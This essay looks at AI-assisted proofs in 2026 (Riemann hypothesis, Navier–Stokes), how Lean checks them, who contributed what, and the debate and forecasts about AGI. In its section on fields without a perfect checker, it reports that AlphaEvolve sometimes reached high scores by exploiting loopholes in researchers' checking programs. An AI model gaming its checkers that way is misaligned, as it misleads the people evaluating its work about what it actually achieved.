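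AlphaEvolve reached the 48 products by improving another program, an optimiser that started from random numbers and adjusted them until a fixed number of products gave the right answer for every pair of matrices. The score depended on how few products the optimiser could manage. Over 15 successive changes, AlphaEvolve altered, among other things, how the optimiser added noise and how it pushed the numbers towards whole and half values. A computer could then confirm the result exactly by multiplying out the algebra.

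DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. In all of these problems, answers can be slightly better or worse, so small improvements could guide the search. A proof checker, by contrast, rejects an argument with a missing step whether the argument is nearly finished or hopeless. Anyone looking for a long proof therefore has to judge which routes are promising long before a checker can help.

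### The problems solved in 2026

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The model proved that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

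*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 more results in October, most of them from a single prompt. On 20 November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. On the same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that the Navier–Stokes result would have been huge news on any other day.

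The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. This would limit how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For primes up to 10 billion, the estimate is about 455,056,000, and the hypothesis implies that it is wrong by less than 92,000. People can count the primes in this range, and the actual error is about 3,100, but the hypothesis implies a similar limit for ranges far too large for anyone to check.

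*The Singularity* (Woit, 2026) lists OpenAI's 4 December disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture, a long-standing question about four-dimensional shapes.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released no paper. He published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask about any proof of this kind. Torres lists them:

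- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step?

People have to answer the first question, which was fairly easy here because Lean's public library, Mathlib, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had not written. Computers can answer the other three. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Rubinstein separately compiled all 175,187 files and ran them through Lean's kernel, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He also ran the 1,484,729 declarations on which the final theorems depend through a second, independently written kernel. None of the checks found an error.

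### What Alpöge and Claude each supplied

The proof is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s on a similar but easier problem, about equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeated roots as many times as they occur. If someone can construct a polynomial of degree 100 that has every solution of an equation as a root ten times over, the equation has at most ten solutions. The number of repetitions is called the multiplicity, and for a polynomial of a given degree, a higher multiplicity gives a lower limit on the number of solutions.

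Mathematicians detect a polynomial's repeated roots by differentiating it. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this method, because we cannot differentiate a number such as 12 in the ordinary sense.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got round this. He had started them on combining "two quite different ideas", one of which was already new, in a simpler setting. He then guided the work to the corresponding situation for the primes, where they considered using a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is a standard construction that turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain would imitate one unit of multiplicity.

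Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or about a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says Claude made tens of comparable suggestions. He also says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, when the argument moved into areas of number theory he had not mastered.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide, describes the rest of the argument in three stages, roughly as follows. The chains of lifts give an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes, across very long stretches of numbers. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would eventually push those sums above the limit, so there can't be one. The zeta function is symmetrical about the line, so there can't be one to the left either.

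People have already begun to simplify this division of labour. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, credits Claude with the idea of using a chain at all. Alpöge, however, writes that the ideas in the simpler setting "led us" to the chain, and he credits Claude specifically with its length. He doesn't make clear who had the new idea in the simpler setting.

His timeline shows that an OpenAI model also contributed. It begins on 6 October with one of OpenAI's results, which Alpöge recognised as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. A different company's model then helped to extend the argument.

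The only evidence for all this is the account of Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude and announced the proof the day after the company's stock-market debut. He wrote the account quickly, and Claude compiled the timeline. Alpöge has no obvious reason to play down his own part in such a famous proof, but he may not remember exactly who thought of what in six weeks of conversation. A full transcript would be much better evidence.

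### Who found the route to a blow-up

People contributed more of the strategy to the work on fluids. Before OpenAI's announcement in September, Alpöge and Buckmaster had shown that a smooth outside force can cause blow-up in the Euler equations, a simpler relative of the Navier–Stokes equations that describes fluids without viscosity. Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA who won the Fields Medal in 2006, explains that they followed an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It builds the flow in layers, each starting as a small, rapidly varying ripple. The slower motion underneath amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates the flow and can amplify a still finer one. If each stage is quicker than the last, infinitely many stages can fit into a finite time.

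Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made this work only with forces that were not perfectly smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster used language models to remove that restriction. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of a year, then came quickly in August. He credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas that made the approach possible. He also says the first machine-written proof Alpöge sent him was the most horrendous he had ever read.

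It is less clear how much help OpenAI's model had. Buckmaster says a team worked on the problem, tried several approaches and started the model on easier questions. He also says he doesn't know what the model itself did. Solving the problem from its statement alone would be much more impressive than following a route the team had picked out, even if the final proof were identical.

The November proof for a fluid with no outside force also followed a known plan. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the plan was to construct by computer an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao describes this as one of the approaches that experts expected to work.

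### Fast search or new ideas

These details support the deflationary view that the models combine what people already know and search very quickly for combinations that work. The best evidence for this view is a result that preceded the Riemann proof. In August, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but proved something new about the zeros of the zeta function while trying. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* calls this AI's first major advance on the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic itself described the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

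"Fast search" is a fair description of AlphaEvolve, which had a score to follow, but it leaves most of the August result unexplained. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, with ten plausible choices at each. There are then 10^100 possible routes, more than any computer could ever try. A successful search must reject nearly all of them without trying them, which mathematicians call judgement when people do it.

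The charge that AI only recombines existing work is harder to assess. Tao's first impression was that the Riemann proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a network of links between number theory and other fields. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Claude's training data presumably included all of that work. But human proofs also draw on earlier work, and people don't dismiss them as recombination if the combination is surprising enough.

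The two views did make different predictions. If models could only recombine, we would expect them to do well on problems that existing tools could nearly solve, and to fail on those that experts thought would need a new idea. The Riemann hypothesis was the standard example of the second kind. Sceptics may be right that it needed only existing tools after all, but anyone can say this about any solved problem, and it doesn't help predict which problems AI will fail to solve next.

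Most of the original proof was padding, or at least avoidable, so its enormous length is weak evidence of brute force. Rubinstein reports that on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new version that proves the same five theorems. The edition written to be readable has about 300,000 lines, less than 2% of the original, and a compact edition has about 76,000.

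Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of move 37, AlphaGo's most famous move. The comparison is apt in one way Yates may not have intended, because people could see that move 37 had worked before they could say whether it had changed the game. In Boden's terms, the Riemann proof is at least combinational. Whether it is transformational depends on whether the chain of lifts gives mathematicians a new way to think about other problems, and after two weeks it is too soon to tell.

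### Proofs that people do not understand

Some mathematicians and philosophers object that a proof nobody understands is not what they wanted. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use to prove other things. Mathematicians used to produce both together, because nobody could write a very long logical proof without having the ideas first. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real solution needs both kinds of proof, and that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result supplied an answer without clearly supplying the understanding.

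OpenAI also published a written proof, but this supports their point more than it weakens it. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the written proof and the Lean proof do not correspond. The computer check therefore establishes that the theorem is true, but not that the written argument is sound.

Tao (2026) had raised a related worry five days before OpenAI's announcement. He pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their fluid simulations work, so a theorem about blow-up would hardly affect them. Mathematicians valued the problem mainly for the methods they hoped to develop while solving it. A machine-made solution that taught them nothing could spoil the problem as a source of further progress. In July, Tao had given a lecture on such questions called "Mathematics in the Age of AI". The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist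 Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports his view that mathematicians need to ask what their field's goals and values are, not just how good AI will become.

Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) disagreed and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash instead. Persiflage first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an infinite library and takes it off the shelf so that everyone can start to read it. After a reader objected, Persiflage agreed that the comparison made Alpöge sound too passive and admitted not knowing how to judge the achievement. Another reader pointed out that no single person understands the whole classification of finite simple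 groups, which mathematicians have accepted for years.

De Toffoli and Duede are right about what mathematicians want from a proof, but their argument is about the value of the result to people and doesn't address how the model found it. If anything, a proof that nobody understands is less likely to be copied from the training data, since somebody would have had to write it first.

Their objection does bear on explanation. A scientist who finds a good hypothesis can normally explain why it is good, and 17 million lines of code without a comment provide no such explanation. Still, the line about √X lifts is short enough for experts to appreciate, and people are working on the rest. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with help from Claude and two other companies' models. The guide does not yet prove the central inequality, but reduces it to 13 unproved statements in classical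 language. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

The August result has already gone through this process. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* describes how Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine proved it again in a more intuitive way and then went further than Claude had. Lamzouri compares the model to heavy machinery that digs up a treasure from an archaeological site, whereas people dig carefully to learn how it got there.

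Yates thinks that producing mathematics may soon stop being a bottleneck. If so, mathematicians will spend more of their time on the careful work of making results intelligible. But Rubinstein's guide shows that models can help with that too, so intelligibility may not remain a human speciality for long. De Toffoli and Duede anticipate this, and say that even an intelligible machine proof would not mean that AI had "solved" mathematics, because mathematicians also develop concepts, connect distant areas and decide which questions to ask.

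### Fields without a perfect checker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". The important word is "definitely". Suppose a model makes 10,000 proposals, one of which is right, and the test always passes the right one:

| Share of wrong proposals that pass | Wrong proposals accepted | Chance that an accepted proposal is right |
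|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| One in a million | 0.01 | 99% |
| 5% | 500 | 0.2% |

A system that is nearly always wrong can still make discoveries if a perfect checker tests its proposals, but it is almost useless if the test passes 5% of wrong proposals, like the laboratory experiment imagined earlier. Generating more proposals doesn't help, because the number of wrong ones that pass increases in proportion.

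Optimisation makes this worse because it also finds weaknesses in the checker. When Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, it sometimes got high scores by exploiting loopholes in their checking programs. Mathematicians can usually notice and close these loopholes, but a biologist whose test rewards the wrong thing may not find out for years.

So the record in mathematics is a fairly good guide to programming, chip design and other work with a precise specification. It is a much weaker guide to fields where tests are slow, noisy or a matter of opinion. Some of the ability should carry over even there, since Lean could not determine which half-formed idea to pursue, and Alpöge and Claude had to judge that informally, as scientists do. But a model may have acquired such judgement by practising on thousands of problems with checkable answers, and no one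 can give it the same practice on questions such as what caused the First World War.

A company that tries thousands of open questions and publishes the 377 its model can answer has shown that the model solves some hard problems, but not what share of them it solves. The published problems may be the ones that happen to suit a machine. Yudkowsky points out that this objection fails for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it for decades as the result that would show AI had become dangerously capable, so it wasn't picked afterwards for turning out to be easy.

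People chose the problem, though, which limits what the result shows about forming hypotheses. Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros lie on a line, wrote that this was very probable, and put aside the search for a proof because he did not need it. Finding a proof also took hypotheses, such as the guess that √X lifts would be enough, and Claude evidently made good ones. But they were guesses about how to prove what Riemann had already proposed.

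The August result comes closest to an exception. The paper names Claude as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. After failing at its assigned task, Claude volunteered to write up what it had found instead, a theorem nobody had asked for. Recognising that a by-product is worth a paper is a modest form of deciding what is interesting. It would be much stronger evidence if mathematicians spent years exploring a conjecture or definition that a model had proposed.

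## What experts infer from performance, and how their forecasts fared

In February 2026, nine months before Alpöge released the Riemann proof, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. Critics replied in the same journal within weeks. Both sides had much the same test results and disagreed mainly about what one can infer from good performance. Another way to compare such inferences is to check the forecasts based on them against what eventually happened.

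### The argument from behaviour

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost every cognitive task that a person can. They don't require perfection or complete knowledge, since no person has either. Chen and colleagues point out that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and they want the same standard for machines. This is an inference to the best explanation, in which intelligence is supposed to explain the behaviour better than anything else would.

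Johnson, who described the article for the university, lists three tiers of evidence:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and they did not require the third because hardly any person reaches it. For the first tier, they could cite a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real people.

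Chen and colleagues also accuse sceptics of retreating to a harder standard after each success. Some sceptics have done so, but sometimes a harder standard is justified. Many people once thought that championship chess required general intelligence. When a program that could do nothing else won at chess, the sensible conclusion was that chess had been a poor test. Raising the standard is more suspicious if the sceptic can't say what result would change their mind.

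Part of the disagreement is over the word "general". In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call critics anthropocentric for saying it requires a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as if the two were the same. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) had used the word more loosely, comparing chatbots to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was weak by later standards but could run many kinds of program. Goldfeder, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and others (2026) find no agreed meaning of AGI and argue that human intelligence is itself specialised. No experiment will settle what the word should mean, but on any of these definitions it matters whether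 we can infer ability from behaviour.

### Pigeons and news sites

Three critics answered in *Nature* with *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give the argument at greater length in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say developers can game benchmarks by training on the tests or on artificial data that closely resembles them. They cite medical models that kept answering correctly after researchers removed information the models should have needed, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions.

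They also think the Turing test is easy to game, citing Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that fooled inexpert judges with superficial tricks. The 73% result gives this view some support. If judges have to choose between a person and a perfect imitation of one, they should pick the imitation half the time. A score well above half suggests that the judges had a mistaken idea of how people write, and that the model happened to fit it.

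Their more important objection is that similar outputs can come from very different processes. In 1964, the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from those without. The pigeons also sorted photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this ability doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the task.

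That is right about the pigeons, which could sort pictures but gave no sign that they could use the idea of a person for anything else. The comparison fits Google's 2012 cat detector quite well, but fits recent language models less well, because they can use one internal representation of a country to answer several kinds of question. Success at many tasks is also harder to explain by narrow tricks than success at one, provided the tasks would need different tricks.

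The critics' other example is closer to scientific judgement. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Loru and colleagues had language models rate the reliability of news outlets, first without any definition of reliability or access to outside information. Quattrociocchi, who took part in the research, and his co-authors report that the models often reached the same verdicts as people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models gave confident verdicts even if the material described the matter as uncertain.

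This is a serious finding about the models in that experiment, because a system that can't tell its strong guesses from its weak ones would be a poor source of hypotheses. But a process that differs from people's is not always worse. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) had people and three newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate the logic of comments on news headlines. Some comments were labelled as written by a person, an AI or a combination of the two. Who wrote a comment has no bearing on whether its logic is sound, yet the labels biased the people more than the models.

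### Whether it matters how the machine was built

In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin accepts that we infer intelligence by looking for the best explanation, but says that such an inference must use everything we know. A shopper who knows that the market is full of convincing wax fruit can no longer identify an apple at a glance. Likewise, we know that engineers built language models to produce text like ours, and that the models did not grow up or go to school. Maudlin thinks that taking this into account is proper reasoning, not bias.

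Maudlin also uses an old thought experiment. An enormous look-up table could list a sensible reply to every possible message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. This proves that good replies don't logically guarantee intelligence. It is a weaker objection to the claim that intelligence is the best explanation for good replies, because that claim only has to beat explanations that might be true. Nobody could build the table, since a keyboard with 50 keys allows about 10^1,699 possible messages of 1,000 characters. Maudlin says the size doesn't matter, because language models show that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good replies without being that big. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show.

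Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, sets a stricter test. He says that we have to explain human behaviour by intelligence because nobody fully understands how the mind produces it, but that we can explain what language models do by a known mechanism, "statistical optimization of token prediction". He would accept that a model has general intelligence only if this mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

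This argument, like Larson's about induction, treats a description of the training as a description of the trained network. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci's standard would also exclude people if neuroscientists could fully explain a brain in terms of its cells. Such an explanation would account for everything the person did without making them any less intelligent.

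A more modest version of Maudlin's point about background knowledge holds. We can infer less about a model than about a person from the same exam result, because we know from long experience which human abilities go together. A person who mastered unfamiliar games as well as GPT-6 Astra did would surely not mistake missing data for a major finding, as Astra did for Epoch. Chen and colleagues are right that behaviour is evidence, but are therefore wrong to suggest that the same behaviour must be equally good evidence about a model and a person.

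### What happened to the critics' claims

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also made several claims about what models could not do. Some of them lasted less than a year:

| Claim in early 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models have solved only isolated open problems, some of them merely obscure | Overtaken by the proofs of the autumn, above all that of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Models struggle with long chains of reasoning | Largely overtaken by the same proofs |
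| Models can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job | Weakened. The best model succeeds on 41% of a set of freelance projects, compared with 2.5% for the best in October 2025 |
| Models are brittle outside curated tests | Partly true. The best models handle unfamiliar games, but still make errors that few people would |
| Models depend on people to set tasks and to check and correct the results | Still mostly true outside fields with an automatic checker. People also chose the famous problems |

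They also cited an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. It is too early to check that figure, and it would be weak evidence about intelligence either way, because firms can be slow to find uses for a very able assistant.

The overtaken claims matter because they were the testable part of the critics' argument. Outputs still don't reveal the process behind them, just as they didn't in February. But the critics expected that process to cause failures on hard, unfamiliar and long problems, and in mathematics it mostly hasn't.

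### The tree and the Moon

Sceptics also discount success because they reject the assumption that any improvement in a program is a step along a continuous path to human intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, called this assumption the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

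AI has a good historical example. In the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, which looked for solutions by search. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun explains what they had missed, using the problem of finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible routes:

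| Cities | Possible routes | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | almost none |
| 10 | 181,440 | 0.0002 seconds |
| 20 | 6 × 10^16 | about 2 years |
| 25 | 3 × 10^23 | about 10 million years |

Someone who had tested the method on only ten cities would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Faster computers would not have helped much, because each extra city multiplies the work.

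Early success can also be a good guide. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander about GPT-2, a language model that could barely count to five. Alexander guessed that GPT-2 would fail to add 4,008 to 2,006, but that a very similar program with a thousand times the data and computing power would succeed, because it would learn the pattern in sentences about sums. Later models did learn to add. Alexander also extended the thought experiment to P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, but there he imagined nearly unlimited resources.

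The General Problem Solver needed vastly more computing for each slightly larger problem, whereas language models kept improving with increases in data and computing that companies could afford. A first step is therefore informative if the method keeps working at several larger sizes, at an affordable cost, and if people are measuring the ability they care about. Prediction loss and reasoning scores have met those conditions fairly well. On the test of naming unrelated words, however, making models larger brought smaller and smaller gains. Dreyfus's warning still applies to forming important scientific hypotheses, because nobody has a comparable series of measurements for that ability.

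### LeCun's alternative

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every field. But he doesn't think making language models larger will get them there. He thinks science depends on finding the right abstraction, a description that keeps what helps prediction and leaves out the rest.

His example is the planets. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards for a while. Astronomers predicted this with complicated rules, but it becomes obvious when one pictures Earth and Mars both orbiting the Sun, with Earth overtaking on the inside. This picture changes the representation but not the observations.

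LeCun and Manyika discuss JEPA, a method intended to learn such representations. One network, the encoder, turns an observation into a compact description, and another predicts the description of what comes next. In a video of a street, the description could keep the positions of the cars and leave out the fluttering of every leaf, which nobody could predict. Because the two networks learn together, the training has to prevent the encoder from giving every observation the same description, which would make the predictions perfect but useless.

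LeCun also wants a world model that predicts the result of an action, so that a system can search for a series of actions that leads to its goal. He says that a pure language model doesn't do this search, and that producing many answers and picking the best is a very primitive version of it. He also complains that developers can't train a model on every question people might ask, so a system that seemed brilliant will suddenly look stupid.

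LeCun objects to predicting every detail, not to learning by prediction in general, and he admits that he was surprised by how well simple prediction worked for text. The experiments on orbits support him to some extent, since whether a network came to represent the force or only the ellipse depended on how researchers presented the positions. But language models have formed useful abstractions while predicting individual words, and GPT-6's success at games without instructions is hard to reconcile with his complaint about unfamiliar questions. He could fairly answer that such systems are no longer pure language models, because reinforcement learning has taught them something like search, but his criticism would then apply to few of the leading systems.

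Physical tasks test LeCun's view more severely than mathematics does. If he is right, systems that learn abstractions from video should overtake language models at tasks such as controlling a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. LeCun also has a stake in the answer, as executive chairman of a company founded to pursue his approach.

### Promises and doubts before 2025

The founders of AI were decades too optimistic. The aim of the 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College was to discover how machines could use language, form concepts and solve problems then reserved for people (Mitchell, 2021, *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*). In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recent optimistic forecasts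 have failed too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still needed radiologists five years later.

Mitchell wrote in 2021 that no AI system was "anywhere close" to forming humanlike abstractions or analogies. Her example was the concept of a bridge, which people easily extend to the bridge of a song or a bridge across the gender gap. She also described letter puzzles. In one, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change ppqqrrss in the same way. A good answer is ppqqrrtt, which treats each pair of letters as a single letter.

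This was a reasonable judgement about the systems of 2021, not a forecast. A forecast that such abilities were decades away would have been wrong, at least for puzzles. By late 2026, the best models had nearly mastered the first set of ARC grid puzzles, which test abstraction in a similar way. Success on these puzzles doesn't show that a model's concept of a bridge is as rich as a person's.

AAAI (2025), a widely quoted report from an association of AI researchers, found that 76% of survey respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. This forecast is harder to score because the question had no deadline and "current approaches" is vague. If a system qualifies as AGI in 2035, people will be able to argue either way about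 whether it is a scaled-up version of 2025 methods. The panel's list of weaknesses is easier to check. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, it included long-term planning, causal reasoning and the inability to keep learning. Models have since become far better at long tasks, so at least part of that list soon became outdated.

### Forecasts with numbers

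Forecasts are easiest to score when they come with a probability and a date. Prediction loss, which engineers use to evaluate language models, then works for people too. A 50% forecast has a loss of 1 bit whether or not the event happens.

Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reviewed its 2022 forecasting tournament, which involved 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The institute later started a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, such as Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis.

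| Event | Forecasters | Probability given | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Experts in the field, 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| AI helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2027 | Median expert, 2025 | 10% | 3.3 bits |

The last row assumes that the proofs of 2026 count towards the question. They may not count in time, which partly excuses the low forecasts. The prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, and some forecasters chose low numbers for that reason. Others gave reasons that the proofs do bear on, writing that AI would need entirely new architectures or that a "pattern matching paradigm" could not supply the necessary creativity. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) stresses how much the experts disagreed, reporting that a quarter of them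 gave at least an even chance by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less.

LEAP also quotes two confident statements from 2025. In January, the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". In June, the president of the Clay Institute, which offers the prizes, said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result 20 months after the first statement and 15 months after the second. The result came about two months later than DeepMind's head had predicted, and from a different company.

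The Riemann proof surprised nearly everybody. Häggström reports that the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 only days beforehand, and that Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month before that. In 2024 Marcus scolded an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the problem. Mowshowitz notes that Metaculus was predicting the 2040s as recently as July, though many people there don't update their estimates often. A Claude model did worst, putting the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%, a loss of 11 bits, and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

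People remember striking examples like these. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, tried to assess forecasts for the previous 18 months more systematically. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and experts had underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it, since what they expected in six months took between six and 18. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow. The period was short and progress was unusually quick, which makes anyone who always expects quick progress look like a better forecaster than they are. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* points out that developers had been promising imminent AGI for years, and that some, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, had since backed away from it.

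### When experts expect AGI

In spring 2026, the LEAP panel forecast whether and when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

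People often quote 2050 as the year by which experts expect AGI, and leave out the condition. With an 80% chance that it happens at all this century, and half of that before 2050, the chance by 2050 is about 40%. By 2039 it is about 20%. (This is rough, because it multiplies the medians of different people's answers.)

The same survey asked for forecasts of the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. If the length had kept doubling every four months, as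 it had been, it would have passed eight hours in the autumn of 2026.

The panel is at least learning, since both experts and superforecasters rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 higher on average in the spring than they had nine months earlier, on a ten-point scale. But forecasters who keep revising in the same direction have probably been revising too little each time.

### Learning from a mixed record

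The record doesn't quite show that the panel's 2050 forecast for AGI is far too late. Most of the recent misses concern mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer, and they probably share one cause, so they shouldn't be counted as separate surprises. The panel's definition of AGI also requires a system to excel in every occupation, including the one where progress is slowest, so an expert could have been wrong by decades on the Riemann hypothesis and still be about right on AGI.

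Nardo (2026) draws a similar distinction between kinds of forecast in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. People who extended the trends on graphs predicted AI's capabilities very well. For example, in *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents. His predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. This method is hard to apply to the quality of scientific questions, because there is still no agreed way to plot that quality over time.

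Both sides have made the mistake of judging AI's general ability from a single task. Simon generalised from small searches to all human work. In 2024 the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted by Häggström, said that if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". He may yet be right, but two weeks after the proof, the best public model still failed at more than half of ordinary freelance projects. Sceptics, in contrast, concluded from a model's silly errors that it could not do serious mathematics.

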